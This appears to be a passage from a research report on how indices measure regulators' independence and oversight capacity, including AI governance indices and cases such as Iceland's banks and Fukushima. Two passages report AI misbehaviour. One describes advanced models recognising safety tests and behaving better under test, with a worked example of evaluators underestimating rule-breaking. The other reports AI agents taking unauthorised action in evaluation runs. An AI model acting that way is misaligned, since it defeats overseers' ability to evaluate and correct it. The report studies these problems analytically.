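A high weight means that an answer is a good predictor of the agency's other legal protections, not that the protection matters more in practice. Funding rules have a low weight because they vary almost independently of the other rules, but a minister who can cut an agency's grant every year may not need to dismiss anyone to influence it. Industry fees also count as the most independent source of funding, which makes sense only if the danger comes from politicians, since a regulator that depends on fees from three large companies may be reluctant to upset them.

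Gaps in the law also cause problems. Gilardi treats a statute with no rule on dismissal as permitting it. Hanretty and Koop found that agencies with no such rule could have more legal protection overall than agencies with a weak one.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, also scores regulators from questionnaires. Its indicators for sector regulators, such as those for energy and railways, give separate scores for independence, accountability and scope of action (the regulator's powers), on a scale from 0 to 6 where 0 is best. Scoring powers separately lets users avoid the confusion that Hanretty and Koop criticise. The OECD's indicators of regulatory policy instead give each country up to 4 points each for consulting the public on new rules, assessing their likely effects and reviewing them later. A government could earn full marks for careful rule-making even if its inspectors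 never visited a factory.

### Law and practice at central banks

Economists faced the gap between law and practice earlier, when they studied central banks. An index from 1992 by Alex Cukierman and two colleagues scores a central bank's legal independence from 16 questions, half of them about limits on lending to the government. As Hanretty and Koop point out, its creators chose the weights that seemed most plausible to them. To capture practice, economists added two measures based on who leaves office and when:

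turnover = 1 / average tenure in years

vulnerability = share of changes of government followed by a new governor within six months

If a bank's governors serve for five years on average, turnover is 0.2. If the bank gets a new governor soon after two of five changes of government, vulnerability is 0.4.

Turkey shows how far practice can depart from the statute. Since 2001, the law has entitled its central bank to choose its own monetary policy instruments. But President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan dismissed three governors between July 2019 and March 2021, the last of them two days after the bank had raised interest rates. Four governors took office and left between July 2019 and February 2024, serving about 14 months on average. That is a turnover of almost 0.9 governors a year, compared with 0.25 if each had served for four years.

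High turnover among central bank governors is easier to interpret than low turnover. A governor may stay for 12 years because politicians respect the bank's independence or because the governor does whatever they want. Records of political pressure have a similar weakness. Researchers can count Erdoğan's frequent public calls for lower interest rates, but a governor who gives in early may never face such demands, so these counts could make an obedient central bank look more independent than a defiant one.

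#### The same measures for other regulators

Hanretty and Koop calculated turnover and vulnerability for 87 regulators in Western Europe, using the careers of 321 chief executives. By this measure, regulators with more legal independence also had more independence in practice. The number of veto players in a country and the strength of its rule of law, measured by the WGI score, also mattered. The rule-of-law result is one of the few that connect a WGI dimension with a record of how governments treat regulators, but it covers only established democracies, and the score may predict less well elsewhere.

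In Portugal, the government decided not to reappoint Abel Mateus as head of the competition authority after he had argued with ministers over aggressive action against former state-owned utilities. The decision broke no law, and an index based on statutes would have stayed the same. But any successor would have had reason to be careful with those companies.

In a smaller comparison, between their legal scores and another researcher's assessments of 16 regulators' independence in practice, Hanretty and Koop found a correlation of only 0.34, which was not statistically significant. Both results are compatible with Gilardi and Maggetti's conclusion in *The independence of regulatory authorities* (2010) that legal independence is neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice. Their conclusion covers independence from regulated industries as well as from politicians, but turnover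 after elections does not measure the industries' influence.

Legal protection can also become much weaker even when the statute that created an agency stays the same. In February 2025, President Trump ordered independent US agencies to align their priorities with his administration's and to submit their rules to White House cost-benefit review. The order exempted the Federal Reserve's monetary policy but not its supervision of banks. *The sad myth of independent agencies*, from the American think tank AEI, argues that the review could improve decisions because these agencies have often neglected economic analysis. That may be right, and an agency that loses independence does not always become less competent. But an agency that must follow the president's priorities is a weaker check on any company the president favours.

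There is some direct evidence that independence helps regulators deal with large firms. In *Political independence, accountability, and the quality of regulatory decision-making*, Hanretty and Koop (2017) studied competition authorities in 30 OECD countries and found that those with more legal independence did better work. Competition authorities regularly confront dominant companies, so this finding is more relevant to oversight than most findings on corruption.

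### What regulators' records can show

Independence is only one part of oversight capacity. An agency's own records can provide information about the other parts, but each kind of record can be misleading in an obvious way.

| Record | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | How many people can work on each supervised company | Totals may include vacant posts and staff with other duties |
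| Budget | Whether the agency can pay for tests and long court cases | Spending may rise only because the agency has new tasks |
| Technical expertise | Whether staff can check a company's claims themselves | Qualifications go out of date, and the best people may be about to leave for the industry |
| Inspection powers | Whether staff can enter a site or demand documents | The agency may never use them, or may depend on the company to explain what it finds |
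| Penalties imposed | Whether the agency acts against violations | Many small fines can hide a reluctance to challenge large firms |
| Penalties upheld | Whether courts support the agency | An agency that brings only easy cases will win nearly all of them |

Researchers need to read these records together because an agency that is strong in one respect can be weak in another. Some governments' AI safety institutes have expertise but little legal power, and some bank supervisors had plenty of staff and powers before the 2008 financial crisis but failed to use those powers.

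Penalties deserve particular care, because a large fine is impressive even when it deters nobody. A company that weighs the risks would compare its gain from breaking a rule with

expected penalty = chance of detection × chance that the fine survives appeal × fine

Suppose a violation earns a company €50 million and the fine is €300 million. If the agency detects one violation in ten and wins 80% of appeals, the expected penalty is 0.1 × 0.8 × €300 million, or €24 million. The company can therefore expect to profit from breaking the rule, even though the fine is six times the gain.

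The fine and the appeals are on record, but the chance of detection usually is not, since nobody has a list of undetected violations. Random inspections can provide an estimate. If inspectors visit 100 of 1,000 factories at random and find violations in 12, there are probably about 120 violators. If ordinary enforcement catches 30 in the same period, it detects roughly a quarter of them. The accuracy of this estimate depends on how well the inspectors recognise violations.

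Inspectors can sample factories, but an industry with four companies has too few to sample. They could instead sample within each company, choosing safety tests to repeat or transactions to trace, much as Olken's engineers chose where to dig. The company must not be able to predict or influence the choice, so the agency needs a legal right of access and enough experts to use it.

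## Indices and case codings made for AI governance

Several organisations now score countries on AI governance itself. These scores should reflect the oversight of technology companies more closely than general rule-of-law scores do. The IMF's AI Preparedness Index and the Government AI Readiness Index, by the British consultancy Oxford Insights, mainly measure a country's ability to use AI. Newer indices focus more on regulation. A group of Chinese research institutions produces the AGILE Index, and the World Economic Forum's *Turning measurement into momentum so agile governance can keep pace with AI* summarises its 2025 edition. The *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) covers 135 countries. The most recent, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), came out in November and assesses how ready 24 countries are to govern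 the most capable AI systems.

| Index | Inputs | Who codes them | Weighting | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMF, 174 economies | Existing statistics and surveys | IMF staff compile other organisations' data | Equal weight for four areas | Singapore first (2023 data) |
| Oxford Insights, 188 governments | Existing data, plus checks on whether a national AI strategy exists | Oxford Insights' researchers | Equal weight for three pillars | United States first (2024 edition) |
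| AGILE Index, more than 40 countries | 43 legal, institutional and societal indicators | Chinese research institutions | None given in the summary | Gap of over 40 points between high- and middle-income countries in implementing regulation |
| Adams and colleagues, 135 countries | Government documents, civil society activity and external datasets | 135 country researchers, with central review | 60% AI policy, 10% civil society, 30% external datasets | Average of 35 out of 100; Norway first |
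| World Internet Conference, 24 countries | Laws, official announcements and other public documents | The report's researchers | None, and no totals or ranks | 51% of ratings for institutions in the top two tiers, but 27% for accountability |

### Borrowed governance scores

Both readiness indices use WGI scores, so errors in those scores affect them too. For regulation and ethics, one of its four areas, the IMF's index uses, among other data, the WGI's government effectiveness score and a World Economic Forum poll that asks managers how quickly their country's laws adapt to digital business models. The WGI also uses this poll, so managers' mistakes can enter the index twice. Oxford Insights' 2024 edition used the WGI's scores for regulatory quality, government effectiveness, and voice and accountability. Most of the questions behind the regulatory quality score give higher marks for lighter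 regulation, so a country that created a strict AI regulator could look less ready for AI.

Adams and colleagues take 30% of each country's score from 15 external datasets on "enabling conditions", such as the rule of law, data protection and the affordability of devices. Each dataset has little weight. Rule of law, for example, is one of two external indicators in one of five equally weighted dimensions, so it makes up 3% of the total (1/5 × 0.3 × 1/2), and an error of 10 points in it would change a country's total by only 0.3 points. A halo effect could distort the total more, because it might raise a well-regarded country's scores in many datasets at once. If it raised all 15 by 10 points, the total would rise by 3 points.

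The external data can also hide how little AI policy a country has. Kosovo scored zero for AI policy, but its score of 61 for enabling conditions gave it a total of 18.6, slightly more than Tajikistan, which scored 11 for AI policy. South Africa finished just above Libya, although Libya's score for AI policy was three times as high. These rankings may sensibly reflect where people are better protected, since AI rules do little without working courts. But anyone who correlated the totals with a general measure of the rule of law would partly be comparing that measure with itself, so the separate AI policy score is better for most research on AI regulation.

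The World Internet Conference avoids the problem by using only public documents. The World Economic Forum's summary of the AGILE Index does not list the data sources, so readers cannot tell from it how much that index inherits.

### From having a policy to enforcing it

Nearly every government has some AI policy, so counting policies would barely distinguish between them. Adams and colleagues found a commitment to responsible AI in 126 or 128 of their 135 countries (they give both figures). Their researchers therefore also recorded whether each policy was binding and whether the government had done anything to implement it. Where a policy covered one of the index's topics, they found evidence of implementation in 55% of cases worldwide and 45% in developing economies.

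Most of this implementation is not enforcement. The most common form was training courses and workshops, which 70 countries had held. Only 28 or 29 countries had an independent oversight body, and 18% required the government to disclose its own use of algorithms. A country could therefore improve its implementation record by training civil servants, without giving anyone the power to penalise a company. The index also leaves out the conduct of AI companies, so it cannot measure whether they comply.

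Another complication is that the index credits the EU's AI Act to each of the 21 member states in its sample, so this one law accounts for 51 of the 76 cases since the first edition in which a topic gained enforceable rules. The data end in September 2025, almost a year before the European Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, so member states received points for protections in this area that nobody could yet enforce.

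#### Penalising governments for their own misuse

Adams and colleagues try to capture abuse of power directly, by lowering a country's score if its government has used AI in ways that pose unacceptable risks to rights. The country researchers looked for credible evidence in several categories, including mass facial recognition, social scoring and discriminatory public services. The final score is

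final score = raw score × multiplier

The multiplier is 1 if the researchers found no misuse, 0.96 if they found one category of misuse, 0.93 for two, 0.91 for three and 0.90 for four or more.

The Netherlands had the highest raw score, at 77.2, but the maximum penalty reduced it to 69.5, in fifth place behind Norway, Italy, Ireland and France. Turkmenistan, one of the world's most closed dictatorships, received no penalty. A free press and independent courts make misuse easier to document, so the penalty can lower a country's score for having them. Adams and colleagues acknowledge this detection bias but argue that the indicator is still worthwhile because they found cases in 35 very different countries, including China, Saudi Arabia and Belarus. That is good evidence that researchers can find some misuse under repressive governments, but it does not make the counts comparable across countries.

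A similar problem affects one of the AGILE Index's main findings. According to the World Economic Forum, countries that publish data on their AI governance score markedly higher for institutional maturity, which it takes as a sign that transparency drives progress. But coders can only credit what they find, so publishing more would raise a country's score even if its institutions stayed the same. The top performers include Singapore, the UK and South Korea, which the World Economic Forum praises for measures such as regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test products under a regulator's supervision. Sandboxes may help regulators learn, but they are weak evidence that a regulator could stop a product.

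#### The November 2026 assessment

The World Internet Conference makes the clearest distinction between adopting a rule and using it. Its researchers answered yes-or-no questions about verifiable facts to place each country in one of five tiers, from S (the highest) to D, on each of 22 indicators. For deployment controls, a legal power to suspend or withdraw an AI system is enough only for tier C. To reach tier A, a country must also have suspended, withdrawn or restricted a system since 2024. Five of the 24 countries reached tier A or S on this indicator, compared with six for reporting incidents and 16 for setting technical standards.

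This is closer to a measure of constraint than anything in the WGI, and a government that disputed its tier could point to the missing document. But a single suspension counts, whether it affected a minor foreign app or the country's largest developer. Some indicators also count companies' own publications, so a country can reach tier A for adversarial testing because its companies publish tests of their own models and agents, even if no public body has tested anything. A "no" means only that the researchers found no evidence, which again favours governments that publish a lot.

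### Who evaluates and who enforces

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) codes individual legal provisions instead of scoring countries. The survey, published in August, covers the EU and 19 countries or territories that host no developer of the most capable models, including the UK, Japan, Brazil and Kenya. Five researchers read laws, guidance, strategies and bills published by 30 July, used AI tools to help extract provisions, and had outside experts check the results. They found 382 relevant provisions in 101 documents. Only 85 of the provisions (22%) were binding and in force.

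The documents name 144 bodies with a role in governing AI, mostly ministries (53) and regulators of particular sectors (33). Only nine are dedicated AI regulators, and five of those, the safety institutes of the UK, Canada, Germany, India and Australia, have no enforcement powers. Of the four with enforcement powers, one is the EU's AI Office, two are in the United Arab Emirates, and the fourth exists only in a Kenyan bill.

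Evaluation and enforcement are therefore mostly the work of different bodies. Eleven jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's can act on what it finds. About half of the 144 bodies have enforcement powers, but most of these are older institutions that specialise in other areas, such as financial supervisors and data protection authorities. A financial supervisor can punish a bank for using an unsafe model but has no authority over the company that built it.

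The duties to evaluate are also weak. Of 136 provisions on testing AI or verifying claims about it, six are in binding law, and two of those apply to model developers. One is in the EU's AI Act and the other in South Korea's framework law, although the paper's abstract counts only the EU's. Ninety involve self-assessment, and 30 allow for assessment by an independent third party. Most provisions name a type of test but do not define what counts as passing.

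Separating evaluation from enforcement can be useful because a company may show more to an evaluator that cannot fine it, much as pilots may speak more freely to accident investigators than to prosecutors. But the findings have to reach someone who can act on them. Schwab and colleagues found that fewer than a quarter of the provisions on assessing systemic risks require anyone to share the results with a named authority.

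#### Scores compared with binding rules

To check that their sample was varied, Schwab and colleagues ranked the jurisdictions on a composite of economic weight, defence, resources and computing power, diplomacy, democratic and AI governance infrastructure, and participation in international AI governance. The ranking was a poor predictor of binding rules. Japan came third but has no binding provisions, while Peru came second from last and has a criminal statute in force. The composite covers far more than governance, so this is not a fair test of an index such as the WGI. Still, Japan's case shows that a rich and influential democracy has not necessarily bound AI developers by law.

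The scores from Adams and colleagues allow a closer comparison, with the UK ranked 7th and South Korea 37th. Yet none of the UK's 12 binding provisions imposes a duty on the provider of a general-purpose model, while South Korea has passed binding duties for developers above a computing threshold. The index also covers topics such as gender equality and workers' rights, and its data predate South Korea's detailed rules of 2026. The UK may well deserve its rank for responsible AI in general, but the rank is weak evidence of its legal power over AI developers.

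The mapping is also limited because it records each body's formal powers but not its staff or budget. A rule's legal form can also understate its force. An expert interviewed about Japan said that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey", and a bank in the United Arab Emirates that ignored the central bank's guidance on AI would risk its licence. Coders who read only the documents would have classed both as soft law.

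### Systems that are hard to evaluate

Legal powers are of limited use to an overseer who cannot tell whether a system is safe. In April 2026, Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, examined whether oversight comes under more strain as AI systems outgrow their overseers' ability to evaluate them. Rost rated six arrangements on six qualities:

- legitimacy, or whether the reasons for decisions are acceptable to the people they bind
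- accountability
- corrigibility, or whether an outside body can correct or stop the system
- non-domination, or whether affected people can contest decisions
- subsidiarity, or whether the lowest effective level of government decides
- resilience under stress

Each rating is strong, adequate, strained or failing. The table lists five of the six arrangements in order of the capability gap between system and overseer, smallest first. The sixth, nuclear inspection, serves only as an analogy.

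| Arrangement | Strained or failing, out of six | Corrigibility |
|---|---|---|
| Sentencing software in US state courts | 3 | Adequate |
| US regulation of AI medical devices | 1 | Strong |
| EU AI Act | 3 | Adequate |
| UK AI Security Institute | 4 | Failing |
| AI developers' voluntary commitments | 6 | Strained |

The number of problems broadly rises with the gap, but there are only five cases, and the pattern depends heavily on the last one, the voluntary commitments. Without it, the counts are 3, 1, 3 and 4. The framework's designer made all the judgments alone, so nobody knows whether another rater would have agreed.

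Confounding is a more serious problem, because the arrangements for the most capable systems are also the newest and have the least legal force. The UK institute fails on corrigibility because no statute lets it block a model, and it would fail for the same reason if it evaluated much simpler systems. The US medical device regulator can recall products and has had decades to learn how to review them. Rost accepts that the sample cannot separate the quality of an institution from the capability of the systems it oversees, and offers the pattern only as a hypothesis. A better test would follow one institution as the technology changes. For example, researchers could compare how well the medical device regulator reviews simple image classifiers and generative AI, but the regulator had not authorised any generative devices when Rost wrote.

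#### When disclosure stops helping

The argument about why capable systems are harder to oversee is stronger than the counts. COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, is a simple statistical model, and its maker keeps the method secret. If a court forced the company to disclose the method, any statistician could check it. Disclosure helps much less with a model that can recognise when someone is testing it. Rost cites research in which advanced models recognised safety tests with nearly 80% accuracy, and argues that even an evaluator with full access to such a model may be unable to tell how it will behave in use.

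Suppose a model breaks a safety rule in 10% of ordinary tasks but only 1% of the tasks it recognises as tests. If it recognises 80% of tests, the evaluator will observe a rate of

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%

That is less than a third of the true rate. More tests of the same kind would make the figure more precise but not more accurate. A regulator with ample staff, legal access and a high score on every index in this section could still approve the model.

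Rost's explanation assumes that overseers' abilities stay roughly the same while the systems improve. But overseers can use AI too, and a regulator with good tools for detecting deception might keep up. No current index tracks whether regulators keep up, because none measures a regulator's evaluation skills against the systems it has to evaluate.

### Why incident counts cannot validate an index

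It is hard to check these indices by testing whether highly rated countries have fewer AI failures, because counts of failures depend on who looks for them and who talks about them. Public databases record failures mostly from news coverage. Schwab and colleagues report that the AI Incident Database recorded 362 in 2025, up from 233 in 2024.

*The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) compared publicly recorded AI failures with measures of state capacity and digital administration across countries from 2016 to 2024. Countries with more capable and more digitised governments had fewer publicly visible failures, after adjusting for the growth of their AI sectors. The simplest explanation is that competent officials choose better systems and test them properly. Another, which Niu suggests, is that competent administrations are better at absorbing failures internally. If a benefits office notices that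 its software has rejected valid claims and quietly pays them, journalists and courts may never learn of the error.

The title refers to imperial China, where officials who controlled the flow of documents could shape what the emperor knew while he kept the formal right to decide. Niu argues that AI systems that select evidence and draft decisions could give a modern administration similar influence over what its leaders and the public see. The panel results are consistent with this account but cannot confirm it, and Niu describes them as a test of plausibility rather than a measure of safety.

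The difficulty is that

visible failures = actual failures × share that become public

Suppose one country has 100 failures, of which 20% become public, and another has 40, of which 50% do. Both would have 20 recorded incidents. If the first country then improved its internal procedures so that only 10% of its failures became public, its count would fall to 10 with no change in safety. An index that had rated the country highly would then appear to have predicted an improvement in safety.

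The count can also be misleading in the opposite direction. A law that requires companies to report incidents should raise it, so a country with better oversight could look less safe than one with no reporting rules. Testing can have the same effect, because a country without a testing institute might not record the events that such an institute would find. Schwab and colleagues note that, in ten evaluation runs, the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 events in which AI agents took unauthorised action against real systems or people.

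Differences in national incident counts may reflect reporting rules and press coverage as much as safety, because reporting laws are still too patchy to make the counts comparable. Schwab and colleagues found only 27 operative provisions on reporting serious incidents, and 19 of them specify no consequence for failing to report. No jurisdiction in their sample has a binding duty to report near misses or a body responsible for combining reports from different companies.

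Researchers could estimate the hidden share by comparing two independently compiled lists of incidents, as ecologists do to estimate the size of an animal population. Suppose journalists have found 60 failures in a country and an auditor with access to government files has found 50, with 10 on both lists. The journalists found 10 of the auditor's 50, or 20%. If they found the same share of all failures, the total is about 60/0.2, or 300. Serious failures are more likely to be on both lists, which would make this estimate too low. Even so, if countries with high state capacity had smaller estimated totals, and not just fewer news stories, that would be evidence that their institutions prevent failures.

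## Case evidence: crises in highly rated countries and an altered ranking

A crisis whose damage is hard to hide can test the predictive validity of governance indices better than incident counts can. A government may leave virus deaths out of its statistics, but demographers can still compare total deaths with those of earlier years. If governance scores measure how well institutions work, countries with higher scores should generally fare better in a crisis.

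### COVID-19 and preparedness scores

The Global Health Security (GHS) Index came out in October 2019, about two months before the first reports of COVID-19. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, produced it with Johns Hopkins University and the Economist Intelligence Unit. It scored 195 countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to epidemics. The average was 40.2 out of 100, according to NTI's *Inaugural Global Health Security Index Finds No Country Is Prepared for Epidemics* (2019). The United States ranked first with 83.5, and the United Kingdom ranked second. Both had some of the highest death rates among rich countries in the first year of the pandemic.

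*The U.S. and COVID-19*, by the GHS Index's producers, explains that the scores rely on public information about national capacities, so they left out how individual US states carried out tests and reported the results. The United States could therefore get full credit for its laboratories even if its officials used them badly.

Early statistical studies were also discouraging. Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, found a weak positive correlation (0.31) between GHS scores and deaths per million up to July 2020, meaning that countries rated as better prepared tended to record slightly more deaths. The correlation for the Joint External Evaluation, a voluntary assessment that the World Health Organization runs, was similar, at 0.37.

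#### The *Lancet* analysis

*Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022) is the most thorough study of the pandemic's first two years. It covers 177 countries and territories up to September 2021 and separates the infection rate from the share of infected people who died. The researchers estimated what each country's rates would have been with average values for factors such as income, altitude and the age of the population. They then compared the adjusted rates with 28 indicators, one at a time. The table shows some of the results.

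| Indicator | Linked to fewer infections? | Linked to fewer deaths per infection? |
|---|---|---|
| GHS Index and Joint External Evaluation | No | No |
| Government effectiveness (WGI) | No | No |
| Electoral democracy (V-Dem) | No | No |
| Low corruption (V-Dem and Transparency International combined) | Yes | No |
| Trust in government | Yes | No |
| Trust in other people | Yes | No |

Trust had the strongest association with infections. If that association was causal, raising trust in other people everywhere to at least Denmark's level would have prevented about 40% of infections, and doing the same for trust in government would have prevented about 13%. Residents of less corrupt countries also reduced their movements more, and these countries had higher vaccination rates, at least among countries rich enough to have plenty of vaccine.

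The result for government effectiveness is weaker evidence against the WGI than it looks. Because they tested 28 indicators, Bollyky and colleagues sensibly set a strict threshold for statistical significance (a p-value below 0.0018 instead of the usual 0.05), which makes it easier to miss a moderate effect. They also adjusted infection rates for income but not the indicators, which shrinks the estimated effect of any indicator closely correlated with income. If government effectiveness correlates with income at 0.8, income accounts for 0.8², or 64%, of its variation, and regressing the adjusted infection rates on it would recover only the remaining 36% of its true effect.

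The same test did, however, detect effects for corruption and trust. The simplest explanation is that a lockdown depends on millions of people choosing to comply, and a rating of the civil service contains little information about whether they will.

#### Correcting for age and missing deaths

Later studies examined how age and reporting affect the death counts. Highly rated countries tend to have older populations, and older people are far more likely to die of COVID-19. Differences in age explained 47% of the variation in deaths per infection in Bollyky and colleagues' data. Highly rated countries also tend to record a larger share of their deaths. If one country has 200 deaths per 100,000 people and records 90% of them, while another has 400 and records 40%, the official figures will be 180 and 160, and the country with twice the deaths will appear to have done better.

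*Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues, 2024) found that better-prepared countries had more complete data. Higher preparedness scores were also associated with lower death rates after correction for under-reporting and age structure. *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* (2022) is consistent with these findings. It found that the outbreak detection score was the part of the GHS Index that best predicted first-wave excess deaths missing from official COVID-19 counts.

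The timing of a test also mattered, since testing the index in the summer of 2020 would have led to the opposite conclusion from testing it a year later. In a small sample of large EU countries and the United Kingdom, Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found that the correlation between GHS scores and death rates was 0.52 early in the pandemic, had disappeared by the end of 2020 and was −0.55 by July 2021. The virus reached some well-connected, highly rated countries first, and their capacities may have helped more once there were vaccines to distribute.

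The corrected association may still reflect little more than wealth. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, compared excess mortality (deaths above the normal level) in 59 countries. Higher GHS scores went with lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021. But advanced economies had an average score of 58, against 47 for emerging ones, and when the researchers analysed the two groups separately, the association weakened and in most years was not statistically significant in either group.

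Two of the index's six parts, early detection and "risk environment", predicted lower excess mortality in 2021 even after Jang and colleagues adjusted for the type of economy. Risk environment includes political and security risks and is the part most like a general governance score. But the study used the 2021 edition of the index, which appeared after most of the deaths it was meant to explain, so the scores could reflect how countries had handled the pandemic. A fair test of prediction would have to use the 2019 scores.

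### Iceland's banks and their supervisor

A banking crisis tests whether a regulator can restrain powerful companies more directly than a pandemic, which tests a whole society. Before the crisis of 2008, almost every index placed Iceland among the best-governed countries. Transparency International ranked it the least corrupt country in 2005, and the WGI put it in or near the top tenth for government effectiveness, regulatory quality, the rule of law and control of corruption. The combined assets of its three largest banks had reached about nine times the country's annual economic output when all three collapsed within a week in October 2008.

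Iceland's parliament set up a Special Investigation Commission, which reported in April 2010. The commission blamed the collapse mainly on the banks' rapid growth, and found that the Financial Supervisory Authority had not kept up with them. The authority had too few experienced staff, and when it found violations, it often discussed them informally with the bank instead of using its legal powers, even if the problem was serious or long-standing. The commission concluded that the authority's director, three governors of the central bank and three ministers, including the prime minister, had been negligent.

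The banks' largest owners had unusually easy access to loans from the banks they owned. The banks had also lent money to investors who used it to buy the banks' own shares. On paper this raised a bank's capital, which is meant to absorb losses, but the bank itself would bear the loss if the shares fell. The commission estimated that such loans financed more than a quarter of the three banks' capital in mid-2008.

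None of this contradicts the high scores, given what they measured. The supervisor could be too weak without officials taking bribes, and the courts could enforce contracts well while the banks grew. A supervisor that preferred a friendly conversation to a formal order probably suited the managers who answered surveys about the burden of regulation. The banks' growth was also no reason for the scores to fall, although it made the same supervisor less and less adequate to oversee them.

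#### Does more supervisory power help?

Countries with more powerful bank supervisors did not have better-performing banks or fewer banking crises, according to a 2004 paper on 107 countries by the economists James Barth, Gerard Caprio and Ross Levine. They used a World Bank survey of bank regulators to build an index of official supervisory power from more than a dozen questions about the law, such as whether the supervisor may stop a bank from paying dividends or order it to change its management structure. Rules that made banks disclose accurate information, so that investors could monitor them, were more favourably associated with bank development and performance.

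Levine and two other economists, Thorsten Beck and Asli Demirgüç-Kunt, then studied more than 2,500 firms in 37 countries. Disclosure rules reduced how often firms said that corrupt bank officials were an obstacle to getting a loan, especially where the legal system was sound, but more powerful supervisors did not. A supervisor that can shut down a bank can also threaten to do so unless the bank lends to a minister's friends, so more power may help or harm depending on who controls the supervisor.

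These results are a good reason not to measure oversight by legal powers, but they do not show that the powers are useless. Governments often strengthen supervision after a crisis, which would make powerful supervisors more common in countries with fragile banks. In addition, the index records what the law allows, and Iceland's supervisor had powers that it rarely used. Disclosure has limits too, since the accounts that Iceland's banks presented to investors included capital that could not absorb losses.

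### Japan's nuclear regulator

Before the Fukushima accident of March 2011, the WGI also placed Japan in roughly the top fifth of countries or higher on the same four dimensions. An earthquake and tsunami cut off the power needed to cool the reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three of them melted down.

In July 2012, a commission appointed by Japan's parliament traced the Fukushima nuclear accident to collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). Its chairman called the accident man-made. The main regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. According to the commission, the agency and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami rising above the level of the site could cause a total loss of power, but the agency did not make the company act. It also failed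 to tell plant operators about the measures the United States had introduced after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to keep reactors cool during such a loss.

The commission found that TEPCO's greater technical knowledge had in effect reversed the roles of regulator and company. The agency depended on the industry's expertise, and the company could use that dependence to delay or weaken new rules. A measure of regulators' formal independence might have detected the conflict of interest within the ministry but would probably have missed the dependence on TEPCO's knowledge. The WGI could hardly have detected either, because a nuclear regulator is a tiny part of what raters consider when they judge a country's government.

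### What chosen failures can show

Iceland and Japan were chosen for this section because their regulators failed, so they cannot show how often regulators fail in highly rated countries. Suppose 4 of 40 highly rated countries (10%) have a serious regulatory failure in a decade, compared with 30 of 100 others (30%). The scores would therefore be useful, but someone who read only the inquiries into the four failures in highly rated countries could easily conclude that the scores were worthless.

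Canada's WGI scores before 2008 were similar to Iceland's, but no major Canadian bank failed in the financial crisis or needed the government to buy its shares. Canada's banking supervisor expected banks to hold more capital than the international minimum and limited their total assets to about 20 times their capital. Canada's more conservative mortgage market also helped, as did the government's purchases of insured mortgages from the banks. Still, the two countries supervised their banks very differently despite having nearly the same scores.

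An inquiry after a disaster also looks for mistakes, and usually finds some. Nobody searched the Canadian supervisor's files as thoroughly, so we don't know how many warnings it overlooked. Whether a disaster happens also depends on more than the regulator. The Onagawa nuclear plant was closer to the earthquake than Fukushima Daiichi and had the same regulator, but it shut down safely, largely because its owner had built it on higher ground.

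The two failures are better evidence of how oversight breaks down than of how well governance scores predict such failures. They do rule out the claim that high national scores guarantee a capable regulator in every industry. In each case, the weakness was in one agency's relationship with a few large companies, which the scores did not measure. A stronger test would compare the 2007 scores of every country that had a large banking sector that year with what happened to its banks, adjusting for the size of the banks.

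### How staff altered the Doing Business ranking

A score can also be wrong because someone changed it. The World Bank's Doing Business report ranked about 190 economies each year on how easy their rules made it to run a small or medium-sized domestic firm. Experts answered questions about an imaginary company that obeyed every regulation, and the report combined their answers into a score from 0 to 100. On many questions, lighter regulation meant a better score.

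Governments cared about their rank in the World Bank's Doing Business report. *Doing Business*, an external review by Alfaro, Auerbach and colleagues (2021), cites a draft World Bank evaluation that linked the report to $15.5 billion of the bank's lending. In January 2018, the bank's chief economist, Paul Romer, questioned changes in Chile's rank. He resigned 12 days after first making his accusations, according to the Center for Global Development's *Data manipulation scandal could topple heads World Bank and IMF explained*.

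In June 2020, members of the Doing Business team reported irregular changes to the 2018 and 2020 editions. Bloomberg's *World Bank Corrects Country Rankings After Probe of Altered Data* (2020) explains that staff made the changes outside the proper review process, without new information or justification in the published method. That December, the World Bank (2020) published corrections for four countries. The table uses the ranks in Scroll.in's *Ease of doing business*.

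| Country | Edition | Published rank | Corrected rank | Other effect of the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 2018 | 78 | 85 | Score falls from 65.3 to 64.5 |
| Saudi Arabia | 2020 | 62 | 63 | No longer the most improved economy |
| United Arab Emirates | 2020 | 16 | 16 | Slightly lower score |
| Azerbaijan | 2020 | 34 | 28 | Joins the ten most improved economies |

China's score changed by only 0.8 points, but countries near it in the ranking had such similar scores that this moved it seven places. Doing Business published no margins of error, so readers could not tell that such a small gap might not reflect a real difference.

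#### The outside investigation

The World Bank hired the law firm WilmerHale to find out what had happened. For *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020*, Machen, Jones and colleagues (2021) reviewed 80,000 documents and interviewed more than three dozen current and former employees. In 2017, the World Bank was asking its member countries for more capital, and Chinese officials had repeatedly complained about their country's rank. The investigators saw nothing improper in the complaints themselves.

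By their account, the final report had already gone to the printer with China in 85th place when aides to the bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, asked how to improve its position. One idea was to include data from Hong Kong, which would have lifted China to 70th. Kristalina Georgieva, then the bank's chief executive, rejected this for political reasons and asked for alternatives. Another idea was to count only the better of the two Chinese cities in the data, but the same rule would have raised the scores of competing countries too. The team's leaders then looked for answers that they could change with some justification and without affecting other countries. They found three, one of which concerned a law unique to China. The three answers covered starting a business, legal rights in lending and paying taxes.

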